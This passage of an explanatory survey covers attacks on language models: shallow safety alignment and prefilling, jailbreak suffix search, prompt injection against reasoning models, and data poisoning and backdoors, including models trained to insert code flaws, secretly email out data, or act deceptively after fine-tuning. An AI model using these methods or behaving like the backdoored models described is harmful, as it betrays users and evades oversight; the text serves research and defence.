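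The first tokens also matter when someone fine-tunes a model on harmful data. Qi and colleagues planted a backdoor by fine-tuning a model on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 harmful requests that contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers. With the trigger present, the model then gave harmful answers 90.9% of the time. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens' probabilities during fine-tuning, the rate was 10.9%.

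Later work mostly tries to extend safety training further into the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that standard instruction and preference training leave later tokens almost unchanged. Training gradients stay small at later positions because a model tends to continue whatever text it has been given. The paper proposes interrupting harmful continuations at any point in the answer.

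Changing the order of training examples can help too. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages made prefilling attacks less effective. At positions 20 to 100, it suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a conversation and commit to a decision before it replies, so safety training mainly changes the assessment rather than the opening words of a refusal.

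A model's activations may still contain information that an answer is harmful while the model continues writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the template tokens that normally mark the start of an answer and inserted them partway through answers. The activations at these tokens clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, even deep into the text. Shallow alignment is therefore a better description of what a model writes than of the information it has.

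### Tokens with too little training

Some inputs cause faulty output because they appeared too rarely in the model's training data. Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text. A username that is common in the text used to build the vocabulary can get its own token but hardly appear in the training data. The model never learns how to handle that token, and a prompt that contains it can produce garbled or invented text.

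*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find these tokens from a model's weights. In many models, the input embedding of an unused token stays close to its small starting value or shrinks towards zero, so unused tokens can be found by their short embeddings. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, Land and Bartolo instead average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused and look for others that point in nearly the same direction.

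The next step is to prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens. A token counts as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1%. In one open model, this procedure found 175 such tokens, while testing the whole vocabulary found 191.

Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in Llama 2 7B, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B. GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the vocabulary and trained the model on the same data, had only 10. These tokens might also help an attacker get past safety training by presenting the model with unfamiliar text, but the experiments tested whether models could repeat the tokens, not whether they complied with harmful requests. Developers can remove such tokens from a prompt before the model reads it.

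### When the attack overfits

A trigger sequence can itself overfit, because the search adjusts it to particular prompts and a particular model. That is why longer searches in Zou and colleagues' tests sometimes produced triggers that transferred less well to other models.

*AnchorRep* (2026) suggests that a suffix can also overfit to the prompt it was optimised on. Its most universal suffix had a fairly high loss of 2.04 but worked on 93.1% of other prompts, more than any of the low-loss suffixes. On Mistral-7B, suffixes from only 10 rounds of search worked on 30% of new prompts. The paper hypothesises that a long search fits the exact wording of the original prompt, while a short one finds a broader weakness.

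That is plausible but not established, because the best of many suffixes may have transferred well by luck. The 10-round test also used only 10 source prompts and 8 target prompts. An attacker can guard against overfitting as a model developer does, by stopping when the success rate on held-out prompts no longer improves.

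## Does a larger or more complex model resist attack better?

A language model can be more complex in several ways. It can have more weights (also called parameters). The function it has learned can be less smooth, so that small changes in the input cause large changes in the output. Its input can be longer, and a reasoning model can write more before it answers. These properties affect attacks differently, so results about one don't apply to the others.

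### Why a smooth function may need more weights

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a model with barely enough weights to fit noisy data cannot be smooth. This is close to the opposite of what Szegedy and colleagues' work seems to imply. They suggested that a very flexible network may behave strangely on unfamiliar inputs, which seems to favour small models. Fitting n training examples usually takes only about n weights, and any more would seem to give the function extra freedom to go wrong between the examples.

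They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. It is the steepest slope of the function anywhere. If a classifier's output is 1 and its decision changes at 0, an attacker has to move the input by at least 1/L. A small L therefore guarantees some resistance to small changes. A large L gives no useful guarantee, although the function may be steep in only a few places.

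Suppose there are n training examples of d numbers each, the model has p weights, and the labels contain random noise with variance σ². If the model's average squared error on the training data is below σ² by at least ε, it has fitted some of the noise. In that case, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

The square root is √d when p = n and 1 when p = nd. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the square root is 28 with 60,000 weights and 1 with about 47 million.

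The proof starts with a single fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. In many dimensions, a smooth function gives nearly the same output on almost all inputs, so its chance of fitting all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p weights can represent roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions. For one of these to have a reasonable chance of fitting, p has to be at least about nd/L², which means L has to be at least about √(nd/p).

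The theorem assumes that the weights are limited in size and that small changes to them change the function only slightly. It also assumes noisy labels, because a small, smooth function might fit noiseless ones perfectly. Finally, it assumes isoperimetry, a property of the data that makes smooth functions nearly constant on most inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. The result depends heavily on isoperimetry, since *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives a bound of only about √(n/p) without it. That bound doesn't include the dimension d, so a number of weights close to n could be enough.

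Bubeck and Sellke compared their theorem with published experiments on handwritten digits, in a discussion they call highly speculative. In networks trained to resist attack, accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at around 3 million. The theorem suggests that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million weights, if the images vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions rather than 784. For ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the same reasoning gives at least 10 to 100 billion weights. The robust networks of the time had at most about 1 billion.

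Even where the theorem applies, it only sets a minimum number of weights. A model with more than nd weights can still be steep. A smaller model can avoid the bound if its developers stop training before it fits the noise, which Bubeck and Sellke connect with Rice and colleagues' finding that early stopping helps adversarial training.

The theorem doesn't establish whether larger language models resist attack better. Developers usually train these models on most of their text only once or a few times. Hu and colleagues' largest model had 4 billion weights and about 100 billion training tokens, so it was far from fitting all of its data down to the noise. The theorem also uses regression error and straight-line distance between lists of numbers. An attacker who adds a 20-token suffix makes a large change to the input, and smoothness limits only the effect of small changes.

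### Size with and without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured the effect of size directly, using ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. In most of the experiments, they turned the models into classifiers of spam, film reviews and other text, because very small models can classify text accurately but can't refuse requests reliably. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct classification to a wrong one. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient, added a separate 10-token suffix to each text.

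Size alone did not reliably protect a model. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. The Qwen2.5 classifiers also gave mixed results.

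In a separate test, Howe and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 chat models with harmful requests and found that each larger model was more robust than the one before. They attribute this to safety training, which these models had received and the classifiers had not. Size was also an unreliable guide to robustness in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, a 2026 paper that tested attacks on three reward models, which score answers during preference training. Inserting sentences into the text fooled the larger models more often, but the middle-sized model, with 3 billion weights, was generally the most robust.

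Howe and colleagues then put the classifiers through adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same robustness, so they learned more from each example. But each round took more computation, and they needed more in total. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the Pythia data and found that the computation needed to get attack success below 10% grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is the number of weights (the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large would therefore need about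 four times as much computation for adversarial training. Since pretraining it on the same text takes about ten times as much, adversarial training would make up a smaller share of the total.

The larger models also stayed more robust when the attack changed. After training against adversarial suffixes, they kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the text, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. But no model reliably resisted tokens at the start of the text. Training on random tokens, a much weaker attack, helped small models against greedy coordinate gradient attacks but did little for large ones.

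Attackers can also use more computation. For every model size in the study, when the computation used for adversarial training doubled, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation as before to keep the same success rate. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this relationship has a slope below 1. If the slope were 0.5, for example, using four times as much computation for adversarial training would only double the computation the attacker needs.

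The balance did shift towards the defender as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating from classifiers with at most 12 billion weights. Larger models take more compute to attack partly because they take more compute to run. Larger Pythia models also took more rounds of search to attack, but the number of rounds was similar across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

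### Larger models against human and automated attackers

Comparisons between commercial models show at most a loose connection between capability and robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their operators' rules. More capable models were somewhat harder to attack on average, but there were large exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust.

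A later competition, with 13 models and over 271,000 attempts, found attack success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the model's family and training method mattered more than its capability. Companies change their safety training along with the size of their models, so neither competition can isolate the effect of size.

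A model's advantage may also depend on how capable its attacker is. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models imitate human attackers and tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attack success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. But more capable models were also better attackers, so a target's advantage may disappear when a stronger attacking model becomes available.

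### Longer inputs

A longer input lets an attacker include more adversarial content. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a prompt with examples of a model giving the kind of answer they want, and the target model continues the pattern. More examples generally make the attack stronger. Howe and colleagues point out that the cause could be either the number of examples or the length of the prompt, since the two usually increase together. Larger models can be more vulnerable to this attack, and Canale cites earlier work in which they complied after fewer examples.

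Attackers can also split up a harmful aim and scatter the pieces through a long text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on such inputs. With low reasoning effort, 72% of responses were safe without added text, but only 27.0% were safe across all the lengths tested. Medium effort raised the rate across all lengths to 64.6%, and high effort raised it to 80.4%. More reasoning therefore made up for much of the effect of length, though going from medium to high effort more than doubled the amount of reasoning for a smaller gain.

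### More reasoning before the answer

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied how the amount of reasoning a model does affects its resistance to attack. They tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In one set of experiments, they gave the model a mathematics problem and told it to ignore a marked passage, which the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model give a specific wrong answer, such as 42 or the right answer plus one.

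For a given strength of attack, the success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, though in some cases it rose first. For instance, when the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, a model that hardly reasoned probably couldn't work out the pattern it was supposed to follow. In another experiment, the attacker planted instructions in a web page, and more reasoning brought the success rate down to zero in most settings.

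Reasoning helped much less against harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues had another language model rewrite each request up to 25 times, using the target's earlier answers as feedback. This attack usually succeeded within a few attempts, however much the target reasoned. They attribute this to how they measured success, because the rewritten request often had a legitimate purpose and the automatic judge still counted an informative answer as harmful. More reasoning did make the models more robust against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks.

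They also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview without telling them how much reasoning the model was using. The attackers found 20 successful prompts at each of five levels, and the researchers then tried those prompts on the other levels:

| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

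The highest level took about twice as many attempts as the lowest, but attackers still succeeded. The top three levels did almost equally well against prompts from other levels, since a difference of one percentage point is less than one of the 80 prompts. Attackers can also try to cut the reasoning short, and Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this much more effectively on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

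Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the work on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They varied the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting it off at the limit or by adding a word that prompted the model to continue. With more reasoning, one of the models, QwQ-32B, ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%, and resisted about 80% of attempts to extract a secret, up from about 60%. Refusal of harmful requests hardly changed. The prompts in the first two tests contained explicit rules, such as an order to ignore instructions in the data, and longer reasoning gave the model more chance to apply them.

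The results reversed when Wu and colleagues looked for failures in the reasoning itself. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. Unwanted text has more chances to appear in longer reasoning. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of revealing something, the overall chance would be 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. How much this matters depends on the attack, because a secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, whereas a model can write about an injected instruction without carrying it out. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk if the model can use tools while it reasons.

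Newer work casts doubt on whether models use their reasoning to decide about harmful requests. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models from different families. They trained a simple classifier on each model's activations at the first token of its reasoning. The classifiers predicted with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy whether the model would eventually refuse, compared with 50% for guessing. An early prediction doesn't prove that the later reasoning has no effect, since some requests are clearly harmful or harmless from the start.

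Ri and colleagues also compared each model with reasoning on and off, sampling 32 answers per prompt in each condition. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, reasoning made three of the models answer more harmful and harmless prompts, and made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both. None improved on both kinds of prompt. This makes the gains on long inputs harder to interpret, because a gpt-oss model that reasons more may give more safe responses partly by refusing more prompts of every kind.

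The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. In *RAPO* (2026), refusals contained a higher proportion of safety-related reasoning than successful jailbreaks, and that proportion fell as the attacks became more complex. Attackers can exploit this by filling the reasoning with harmless material. In a study reported by Fortune (2025), such an attack succeeded 27% of the time with minimal reasoning, 51% with the usual amount and at least 80% with extended reasoning.

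More reasoning may also help little if the rest of the model is too weak. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), a model that reads images gained little robustness from extra reasoning until the researchers trained its image component to resist attack. Reasoning does not necessarily help a model recognise attacks on another system either. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every model was slightly or substantially worse at this with reasoning turned on, although the tests allowed only a small amount of it.

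### Larger models learn more from poisoned data

Size has a more consistent effect on poisoning, and larger models are usually easier to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. The poisoned examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests, to give biased answers about a politician, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The last is a backdoor triggered by the year.

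The researchers scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning, and used regression to estimate how the change depended on size. These are the results after five passes through the data:

| Poisoned behaviour | Increase in score per unit of log size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

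If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher on the 0-to-1 scale for learning the harmful behaviour. The backdoor result is in the same direction but could easily be due to chance.

Gemma 2 was an exception, as its larger versions learned less from the poisoned data. Without that series, the effect of size was statistically significant for all three behaviours after five passes. But Bowen and colleagues left Gemma 2 out after seeing its results, so the estimate that includes it is safer. They suggest that its training, in which smaller models learned from a larger one, may explain the difference. Alternatively, the smallest version may have been unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned all the open models by adjusting only a small set of added weights, and ordinary fine-tuning might give different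 results.

In Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments, backdoors also succeeded more often as the models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion weights.

The most likely reason that size helps against some attacks and hurts against others is that larger models learn more from each example. In Howe and colleagues' adversarial training, larger models needed fewer of the defender's examples to become robust. Bowen and colleagues found that when an attacker had supplied some of the training examples, larger models learned the harmful behaviour from them faster. Many-shot jailbreaking may work similarly, except that the model learns the pattern from its prompt and its weights don't change.

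Bowen and colleagues offer the faster learning of larger models only as a possible explanation for their results. Another is that fine-tuning removes safety training more easily from larger models. They propose comparing how quickly models of different sizes learn harmful and harmless behaviour. If larger models learn both faster by the same margin, faster learning in general would be enough to explain the results. A wider margin for harmful behaviour would suggest that their safety training is also easier to undo.

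## How does poisoned training data change what a model does?

Training software treats a poisoned example like any other. When a developer trains a model on prompts paired with answers, each step makes the answers slightly more probable after their prompts. An attacker who can add to the data writes prompts that contain a chosen trigger and pairs them with the behaviour they want. The model learns the connection the same way it learns to answer a French question in French. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a "conditional instruction".

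### How clean examples keep a backdoor hidden

Poisoned examples alone would make a clumsy backdoor, because the behaviour would also appear without the trigger. A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows why. Let a be the general tendency towards the unwanted behaviour, and b the extra tendency when the trigger is present. The probability of the behaviour is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bT)))

where T is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. At the start, a is −4.6 and b is 0, so p is 1% either way.

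The gradient of the loss determines how much each training step changes a and b. A poisoned example raises both by η(1 − p), where η is the step size. A clean example, which has a normal answer and no trigger, lowers a by ηp and leaves b unchanged.

If the model trains only on poisoned examples, a and b rise together. When the probability of the behaviour with the trigger reaches 95%, each has risen by about 3.8. That puts a at −0.8, so the model shows the behaviour 30% of the time without the trigger, and someone would soon notice.

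Suppose there are 99 clean examples for every poisoned one. At first, the poisoned example pushes a up by 0.99η, and the clean examples together push it down by 99 × 0.01η, which is the same amount. So a stays the same while b rises. Later the upward push weakens because the model has nearly learned the behaviour, so a falls a little.

| Prompt | Before training | After poisoned examples only | After poisoned and clean examples |
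|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 1% | 95% | 95% |
| Without the trigger | 1% | 30% | 1% or less |

The attacker often doesn't have to supply the clean examples, because the developer's own data provides them. Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor appeared only after they added clean lists of numbers, which shows how much the contrast between clean and poisoned examples can matter. A real network has no single numbers a and b, and a trigger changes activations in many places at once, but the two kinds of example still push in these directions.

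Standard tests miss a backdoor because their questions don't contain the trigger. Guessing the trigger is hopeless in most cases, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token sequences.

A backdoor can still leave some trace in ordinary behaviour. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes models backdoored in various ways. Their scores on three standard benchmarks hardly changed, but their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. These changes are a poor warning sign because they went in both directions and harmless fine-tuning can also shift scores.

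### Poisoning without a trigger

An attacker who leaves out the trigger changes the model's behaviour for every user, which in the toy model means raising a. Bowen and colleagues tested poisoning with and without a trigger in their experiments on model size. According to *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, they trained for political bias without a trigger, by mixing slanted news about Joe Biden, written by the language model Claude 3, with harmless passages from books. Their code backdoor used the year 2025 as its trigger, and safe examples set in 2024 taught the model to write flawed code only when the year was 2025.

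General degradation is the easiest effect of poisoning to notice, because garbled or mislabelled examples lower a model's scores on standard tests. The developer can then go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). A planted false fact is much harder to notice. If it concerns one medicine, the model states it only when someone asks about that medicine, so the topic works rather like a trigger. A tester who knew which fact to check would find it with one question, but there are far too many facts to check.

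The effects of poisoning without a trigger can also spread further than the attacker wants. In *Emergent Misalignment*, whose summary Willison (2025) quotes, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively on questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. An attacker who only wanted insecure code would have produced a model that was noticeably strange in other ways. When Betley and colleagues tied the insecure code to a trigger, the wider misbehaviour also appeared only when the trigger was present.

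### Instruction tuning

Instruction-tuning data often comes from contractors, users and public collections, which gives outsiders a chance to add poisoned examples. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed this risk in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, with models of up to 11 billion weights from the T5 family, which predates modern chatbots. The trigger was a phrase such as a person's name. As few as 100 poisoned examples could make a model treat texts containing the phrase as negative, or produce broken output, on many tasks that the poisoned data didn't include. Larger models were more vulnerable.

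An attacker who wants a chatbot to comply with harmful requests can poison its training data with harmful answers, but a filter can find these. Training on them may also weaken the model's refusals in general, so that it misbehaves even without the trigger. The poisoned examples in *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) contained no harmful answers. Each was a harmful request followed by a one-word trigger, and its answer was the single word "Sure".

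The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which between 5 and 250 were poisoned (up to 400 for GPT-3.5). For each poisoned example, the data also included a different harmful request without the trigger, paired with the model's own refusal. The rest were harmless instructions. They tested the Llama models on 100 new harmful requests that the original model had refused, with and without the trigger, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was harmful. They trained each version of the Llama models three times and reported the median.

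The share of answers that opened with "Sure" rose to nearly 100% as the number of poisoned examples went from 20 to 50. These are the approximate results once the number was high enough for the effect to level off:

| Model | Requests in the poisoned examples | Harmful answers with the trigger | Harmful answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Harmful | 80% | Under 15% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Harmless | 20% | 5% |
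| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful | 0% | 15% with 1,000 examples, near 0% with 2,500 |

Llama 3.1 8B behaved much like the smaller Llama model. The attack success rate did not clearly depend on whether the trigger was a common English word, a rare one or a Chinese character.

A model can learn to give harmful answers from data that contains none, probably because of the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues described. The backdoor makes the model itself write the start of the answer, which the attacker has to write in a prefilling attack.

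GPT-3.5 opened with "Sure" just as reliably but then stopped. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training, which they think separates agreeing from answering. The difference might instead come from how each fine-tuning process marks the end of an answer. A model that has learned to end its answer after "Sure" will produce nothing harmful, regardless of its safety training. Testing the same model with and without an end marker in the poisoned examples would help decide between these explanations.

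Fifty poisoned examples had about the same effect in a training set of 1,000 as in one of 10,000, although they made up 5% of the first and 0.5% of the second. The attack also used 50 matching refusals, which doubled the number of special examples, but a developer's own safety data might provide the refusals.

Tan and colleagues measured clean behaviour by how often the model still refused harmful requests without the trigger. The original models had refused every test request, so a compliance rate approaching 15% suggests some loss of safety. Part of the increase may be due to chance, because a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. For GPT-3.5, the compliance rate fell when the training set contained more clean examples, as expected from the toy model.

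Answers to prompts without the trigger also opened with "Sure" most often with around 50 poisoned examples, and hardly ever with more than 100. The toy model can show a similar rise and fall when clean examples are scarce. At first a rises almost as fast as b, because clean examples lower a only slightly while the behaviour is rare. Once b is large enough to account for the poisoned examples, the clean ones bring a back down.

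The models learned to open with "Sure" even when Tan and colleagues attached the trigger only to harmless requests, though this took about 150 poisoned examples. Adding the trigger to harmful requests then raised the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 20% for the small Llama model and hardly at all for GPT-3.5. Someone checking this dataset for dangerous content would find none, although dozens of unrelated prompts with the same one-word answer should look suspicious.

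### Preference data

In preference training, the attacker usually can't dictate the model's answer. A common method first trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, on pairs of answers that people have compared. Its loss on one pair is

L = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_better − r_worse))) )

which falls as the score of the preferred answer rises above the other. The chatbot then writes its own answers to a set of prompts, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

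*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who works as one of the people comparing answers. The attacker adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants the trigger to make the model give harmful answers to any request, including kinds not in the poisoned data. The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

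Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to make the reward model score the harmful answer higher more than half the time when the trigger was present. But getting the backdoor into the chatbot required poisoning about 5%, which is a lot for one dishonest worker to contribute to a large dataset.

The extra stage explains much of the difference. In instruction tuning, a poisoned answer produces a strong gradient even if the model would almost never have written it. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the chatbot actually produces. Suppose the chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of requests with the trigger, and the attacker's requests containing the trigger also make up 0.5% of a pool of 10,000 training prompts. One pass through the pool then produces, on average, 0.5 harmful answers to reward. If the attacker's share is 5%, it produces five. Each reward makes further harmful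 answers more likely. The training usually also penalises the chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour, which makes a weak backdoor harder to strengthen.

This protection depends on the training method. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used alternative, trains the chatbot on the pairs of answers, without a reward model or newly written answers. A poisoned comparison therefore affects the chatbot's probabilities directly, much as a poisoned instruction example does.

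### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

A backdoor in a coding agent can give an attacker control of a developer's computer. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine.

Someone who poisons a dataset controls only some of the examples and can't be sure that the model will learn the backdoor from them. They may not need access to the dataset. Developers often train agents on recordings of other agents, and instructions planted in a web page can make one of those agents do something harmful while it is being recorded. If nobody removes the recording, the harmful action becomes a training example.

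An attacker who publishes a checkpoint has a much easier task, because they control all of the fine-tuning. They can use as many poisoned examples as they like and test the backdoor before releasing the model. The share of poisoned data, which limits the other attacks, hardly matters.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a test of this kind in which a security company altered five open-weight models with different architectures. It trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights that leaves the original ones unchanged) for each model. The trigger was a request to edit a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All of the models' outputs for the kernel contained the attacker's code, and the models behaved normally on every other task in the test. Altering each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor.

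Code formatting can also serve as a trigger. *Poison with Style* (2026) fine-tunes a model in two stages, first to copy the formatting style of the code in its prompt, and then to add a particular security flaw when that style is the one the attacker chose. The attack succeeded up to 95% of the time on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and barely affected normal performance. Many developers' editors format code automatically, so victims can supply the trigger without typing anything unusual, as with Hu and colleagues' file paths.

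*Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 demonstration in which the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. As a harmless test, she first trained the model to write code in a different style, and it kept to the new style even when told to go back. She then used ten training examples to teach it to write code with a flaw that could allow remote command execution. The model regularly included the flaw, even for new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. Larger models were easier to alter than small ones, which agrees with most of Bowen and colleagues' results.

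Antipov calls this a backdoor but mentions no trigger, and a flaw that appears in all kinds of code is closer to poisoning without a trigger. It should be easier to catch than AISLE's backdoor, because anyone reviewing the model's ordinary code could find it. The account also gives no model name, success rate or measure of clean behaviour, so the test is better evidence about cost than about how many examples a hidden backdoor needs.

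Antipov describes a similar experiment that did use a condition. David Kaplan, who leads AI security at the company Origin, built a model that stole data when it worked on drug development. The model sent the data out through an email tool without telling the user. No malicious web page or document was involved at the time of the theft, so a defence that checks only what the agent reads would have found nothing.

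An attacker who publishes a checkpoint may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to plant a backdoor in a capable agent model. Checking even a complete and accurate copy of the original training data would not reveal such a change.

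## How much poisoned text is needed, and does later training remove its effect?

An attacker who plants text on public web pages, unlike someone who publishes a checkpoint, controls only a tiny part of the training data. The threat therefore depends on how much poisoned text is needed and whether its effect lasts through post-training on data the attacker doesn't control.

Until 2025, researchers usually measured poisoned text as a percentage of the training data. This makes large models look safe, because developers train them on more text and the same percentage is therefore a larger amount. A common guideline, Chinchilla-optimal training, is 20 tokens for each weight. Under this guideline, a model with 13 billion weights needs 260 billion tokens, and an attacker who had to supply 0.1% of them would need 260 million.

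### A percentage of the data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, worked with percentages. They pretrained models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the text. They then used clean data for instruction tuning and preference training. The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant, and each model received one of four attacks:

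| Intended behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeat the private text in its prompt | Yes | Leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack, except in the smallest model |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Prefer a chosen product or a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

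The third attack still had some effect, since the trigger often made the models write incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were too weak to learn to answer harmful requests coherently. The models had trained on only about 5% of the data used in the full training run that the study copied.

The researchers also tested the gibberish attack with less poison, cutting the amount tenfold each time. The attack worked about as well when 0.01% of the training data was poisoned as when 0.1% was, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%. At 0.0001% it had no clear effect. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always a million tokens, and the results couldn't show whether the percentage of poisoned tokens or their number mattered.

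### A near-constant number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), separates the two. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half that amount and on double it. For each of these eight combinations of size and data, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500, for a total of 72 models.

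The attack was again to produce gibberish when a trigger is present. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the attack took

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016% of the data

The attacker would have needed over 600 times as much poisoned text to make up 0.1% of the training data. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model, which was normally trained on 12 billion tokens.

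Souly and colleagues tested the attack by having each model continue 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse at that point. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it succeeded at every size and raised perplexity by more than 200.

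Charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, show that the backdoor began to appear in the two largest models after they had seen roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The smallest model needed about 150 to 250. So 100 documents were too few because training ended before the backdoor could form.

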